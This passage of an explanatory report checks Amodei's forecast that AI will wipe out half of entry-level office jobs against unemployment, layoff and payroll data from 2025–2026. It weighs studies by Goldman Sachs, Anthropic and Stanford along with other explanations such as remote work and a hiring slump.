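The precedent holds if people remain necessary for some part of the job and customers want much more of what it produces, or if displaced workers can move to jobs that machines can't do. Amodei expects AI to eventually eliminate both possibilities. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former AI chief, disagrees. "There is nothing qualitatively different between the previous technological revolutions and this one," he told Axios (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). LeCun called AI another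 set of tools that makes people more efficient, and advised listening to economists rather than chief executives.

This asserts the point in dispute and doesn't address Amodei's argument that earlier machines covered only a small part of what people can do. Economists don't settle the question in LeCun's favor either. Many doubt the warning, but Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, say that nobody can yet rule out any of their three scenarios.

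Amodei is less convincing on comparative advantage, the principle that people can still find work at whatever they are relatively best at, even if AI is better at everything. He replies that if AI were thousands of times more productive, the cost of dealing with people might exceed the value they added, and even if it didn't, their wages might be very low. That may be true of some future system, but nothing an employer can buy now is close to that productive.

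Total employment also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Lichtenberg points out that cheaper legal services could be good for law-firm partners but bad for first-year associates, because AI can do their document review. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) build a model in which even people who keep their jobs could see large and uneven changes in pay as the mix of tasks shifts. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that job losses among young workers were concentrated where AI automates work rather than augments it. Cuban's new companies could therefore raise total employment while beginners still struggled to start their careers.

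### How fast do chatbots hit their limits?

Morrow was writing about the chatbots of May 2025, and the faults she listed were real. Although she described the technology as a "quasi-reliable text predictor", she allowed that it could probably generate her newsletter and mimic her voice, which is a fair amount of white-collar work.

The larger difficulty is that the warning was about the next one to five years. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could complete real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The test included 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the original brief and files. It succeeded if human evaluators judged that its work met the brief at least as well as the professional's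 and that a reasonable client would have accepted it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

Five months after the column, the evidence favored Morrow. But Mazeika and colleagues also found steady improvement when they compared the agents with one another, so one score from 2025 can't show whether a forecast that runs to 2030 is right.

Completing a project is still different from holding a job. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires dealing with other people, which takes up much of a junior employee's day. But they included a good deal of design, audio and video work, and AI was already better at writing and coding than at these, so the index could understate what AI can do in an ordinary office.

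Even so, AI work that is mostly right saves an employer nothing if finding the mistakes takes as long as doing the job. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that no job in the Labor Department's database has all of its tasks handled by Claude, and that complex work still depends on people to direct AI systems and catch their errors. As Lichtenberg reported, McCrory also pointed to evidence that people who know their field succeed with Claude more often and recover better when it goes wrong. Beginners are least able to catch its mistakes, so the unreliability Morrow described may protect experienced workers more than the entry-level ones Amodei warned about.

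## What has happened to entry-level office work since the warning?

Amodei gave a range of one to five years, which runs from May 2026 to the end of May 2030. By early December 2026, just over six months of that period had passed. That is enough time to see whether the labor market is moving in the direction he predicted, but not whether his prediction will come true.

### How to score the forecast

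The loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment of 10% to 20% are separate predictions and should be assessed separately. People often quote them loosely. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, says Amodei predicted the loss of half of white-collar jobs. Omitting "entry-level" makes the claim far bigger.

The official unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of households and counts people who have no job and are looking for one. It can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, as it did in the 2007–2009 recession, when it doubled from 5% to 10%. A rise would point more clearly to AI if unemployment also rose faster among people whose jobs AI can do than among everyone else.

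No agency counts entry-level white-collar jobs. The nearest substitute is the number of people in their early twenties who work in AI-exposed jobs, meaning jobs with a large share of tasks that AI can do or that people already use it for. Payroll records show this number month by month. For Amodei to be right, the number would have to fall to about half its May 2025 level. Age is only a rough guide to who is entry-level, since some beginners are 40 and some 25-year-olds are already managers.

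Half of entry-level office jobs could disappear without unemployment reaching 10%. In the payroll data that Stanford researchers use, workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of employees, and a little over half of them had AI-exposed jobs in late 2022. If half of those jobs disappeared, fewer than 3 in every 100 employees would lose their work. Even if all of them kept looking for work, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 7%. It would reach 10% only if AI displaced many experienced workers too. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, calculated in March 2026 that laying off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce would raise unemployment from 4% to 13%.

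### Unemployment and layoffs

Unemployment was 4.2% when Amodei gave the warning. It was 4.1% in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and 4.0% in November. The rate would reach 10% if about 10 million more people were looking for work.

The November unemployment rate of 4% makes the job market look healthier than it was. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) explains that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that the rate fell only because the workforce shrank by about 178,000. The workforce had shrunk by 1 million over the year, but counting all of those people as unemployed would still put the rate at only about 4.6%.

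Companies have also blamed few layoffs on AI so far. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of them from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or fire roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centers were 319,000 above their normal trend, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished and offer little to entry-level office workers such as junior copywriters.

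The count of 208,000 could be far too low. It includes only announced layoffs that the company attributed to AI. It leaves out jobs that disappear when employers stop advertising junior positions or let teams shrink as people leave. Axios had described employers freezing their hiring before they laid anyone off, so the count would miss the early stage of what Amodei predicted. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries, roughly twice the monthly average in the layoff count.

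It could also be too high because of "AI-washing", in which companies credit AI for cuts they made for other reasons. A company with falling sales, or one that hired too many people during the pandemic, looks better to investors if it says AI has made it more efficient. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) describes AI job destruction as a story that companies used to justify layoffs. Some cuts are hard to classify, because a company that lays people off to pay for data centers can truthfully say AI was the reason, even though AI isn't doing their work. Andy Challenger, whose firm tallies announced job cuts, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing the workers, the money that had paid for them was going to AI.

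Challenger's monthly numbers show why these attributions are weak evidence. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. A change in AI's abilities doesn't explain a drop that large in five months. A few large announcements can swing the count, and so can a change in what executives want the public to hear.

Goldman's comparison of industries is more useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's stated reasons. Outside manufacturing, industries that use more AI have had weaker job growth and higher unemployment, with the clearest damage in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the Goldman economist Sarah Dong, who wrote that the impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months". This is a correlation,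 though, and technology companies, which are among the heaviest users of AI, had other reasons to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

### What Anthropic's own economist found

McCrory, now Anthropic's chief economist, reviewed 18 months of the company's research in his July 2026 essay. He wrote that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" so far, Lichtenberg reported.

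McCrory's main evidence updates the analysis he and Massenkoff published in March. They scored about 800 occupations by how much of the work people were already using Claude for, giving automation full weight and augmentation half. Computer programmers scored highest, with 75% of their tasks covered, while cooks and bartenders scored zero. They then compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with that of the 30% who had no exposure. The gap between the two groups had barely changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point, so they would have caught a doubling of unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6%, but could have missed a rise of less than 1 point.

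Researchers found that after ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI at a rate 14% lower than in 2022. Workers over 25 saw no such drop. The result for the younger group was only just statistically significant.

McCrory accepted in his essay that hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI had weakened. But he said it is hard to separate AI's part in this from the post-pandemic slowdown, tighter money and remote work, according to Peregian Digital Hub's summary of the essay, *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026). 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, also cites his point that job postings for software engineers had rebounded since May 2025 by more than the average for other jobs. This counts against the warning, because programming is what people use AI for most, but the figures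 don't show how many of the postings were for beginners.

He also forecast, according to Lichtenberg, that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year. If he is right, the first part of Amodei's window will pass without the predicted rise, but nearly three years of it will remain.

These findings come from the company whose chief executive issued the warning. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had good reason to welcome evidence that its product wasn't putting people out of work. But McCrory was also publicly contradicting the impression his boss had given, which is unexpected from a company economist. His unemployment figures come from the government's survey, so outsiders can check them, but they can't easily check which jobs count as exposed. That depends on Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, which leave out the use of competitors' products.

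### The Stanford payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use data from a different source, the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 version of their *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up, using ratings that did not come from Anthropic, and tracked employment by age in each group.

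Like McCrory, they found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, total employment grew by about 4% from November 2022 to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while in the other three it rose by about 10%. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, there would have been 110 of them for every 100 in 2022, but there were only 89. The shortfall is therefore

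1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from employers hiring fewer of them rather than pushing them out. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in occupations exposed to AI as elsewhere. Base pay hardly changed.

About 11% of the jobs disappeared, and the rest of the 19% shortfall is growth that never happened, so the shortfall doesn't mean that Amodei's 50% is already two-fifths complete. Most of the shortfall also predates any effect he could have been forecasting, because it was already 15% in July 2025. If it kept widening at the pace of the following eleven months, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, which would be very bad for young office workers but still less than 50%. However, Amodei expects AI's effects to speed up, so a straight-line projection doesn't fairly represent his forecast.

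Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they haven't shown AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for caution. In a slightly different comparison, limited to firms they could follow back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. The difference shrank to 9 points when they accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. When they also accounted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

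How much this weakens the case against AI depends on why education matters. Perhaps employers want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or perhaps AI is good at what people learn in college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which gives some support to the second explanation.

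The evidence has other weaknesses. Employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's records, which overrepresent big firms, than in national surveys.

### Interest rates, remote work and a hiring slump

Interest rates don't explain the Stanford gap well. They rose steeply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. But the 18-point difference is unchanged after adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

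Remote work is a better-supported explanation. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied college graduates under 29, whose unemployment averaged 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic and 3.7% from 2022 through 2025. They attributed 64% of the increase to remote work, The Daily Upside reported, and noted that it began before AI spread. Natalia Emanuel, a New York Fed economist, wrote on the bank's blog that new graduates are harder to train remotely, so companies with scattered teams may prefer experienced workers, CBS News reported. Remote work could explain much of the rise in graduate unemployment, but not why young people's jobs have declined most where AI automates the work. Accounting for remote work reduces the Stanford difference only from 18 points to 15.

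The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* blames a general slump in hiring. Employers are hiring less and workers are staying in their jobs in every industry, not just in those that employ many young graduates. The information sector, supposedly among the most exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. Beginners suffer most when hiring slows because they don't already have jobs to keep. But comparing industries is a crude way to look for AI's effects, since banks, hospitals and retailers all employ accountants and customer-service staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find their gap when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

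The most direct test of the class of 2026 is *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), which used the government's household survey to see whether graduates' unemployment jumped in June, July and August, when many of them were looking for their first job. Their unemployment rate didn't rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. Counting people who said they wanted a job but whom the official rate leaves out made the graduates' rate nearly 2 percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

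Their result contradicts the Stanford study less than it seems to. A graduate who fails to become a financial analyst and takes a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupations in ADP's records, but she isn't unemployed.

The New York Fed tracks such cases as underemployment, meaning graduates in jobs that don't require a degree. In the first quarter of 2026, 41.5% of recent graduates were underemployed and 5.7% were unemployed, Quartz (2026) reported. For the previous quarter, the New York Fed had put underemployment at 42.5% and unemployment at 5.7%, up from 5.3% in the summer of 2025. Graduates' prospects had worsened somewhat since the warning. But around four in ten recent graduates were underemployed well before ChatGPT, so the high level alone is not evidence that AI is to blame.

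### Why low unemployment doesn't settle it

Total unemployment can stay low while young people find it harder to start a career, because nobody has to lose a job for this to happen. At Anthropic, for example, the junior share of technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, according to a company report quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). Over the same period the company tripled in size and hired more technical staff than before, so it appears in the national figures only as a growing employer. The juniors it might have hired count as unemployed only if they are out of work and searching, and they may instead be working elsewhere, still studying or no longer looking.

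So a rate of 4.0% doesn't rule out damage to entry-level work. Weak hiring of young people would be the first sign if Axios's account of hiring freezes followed by layoffs were correct, but it can't confirm the warning because it would also occur in an ordinary hiring slump, which could end without layoffs.

The layoffs may also be delayed until a recession. Goldman's Joseph Briggs looked at several decades of data on routine jobs such as clerk, secretary and machine operator. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that these jobs' share of employment held steady while the economy grew, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't recover afterward. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

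Briggs expects AI eventually to displace up to 9% of workers. In June he had predicted that a similar number would move to new positions over a decade, a much milder forecast than Amodei's. If he is right about the timing, a calm job market in 2026 is weak evidence about 2030, especially as only a quarter of American workplaces use AI so far. A recession before then would push unemployment toward Amodei's range and make it much harder to tell how much of the rise AI caused.
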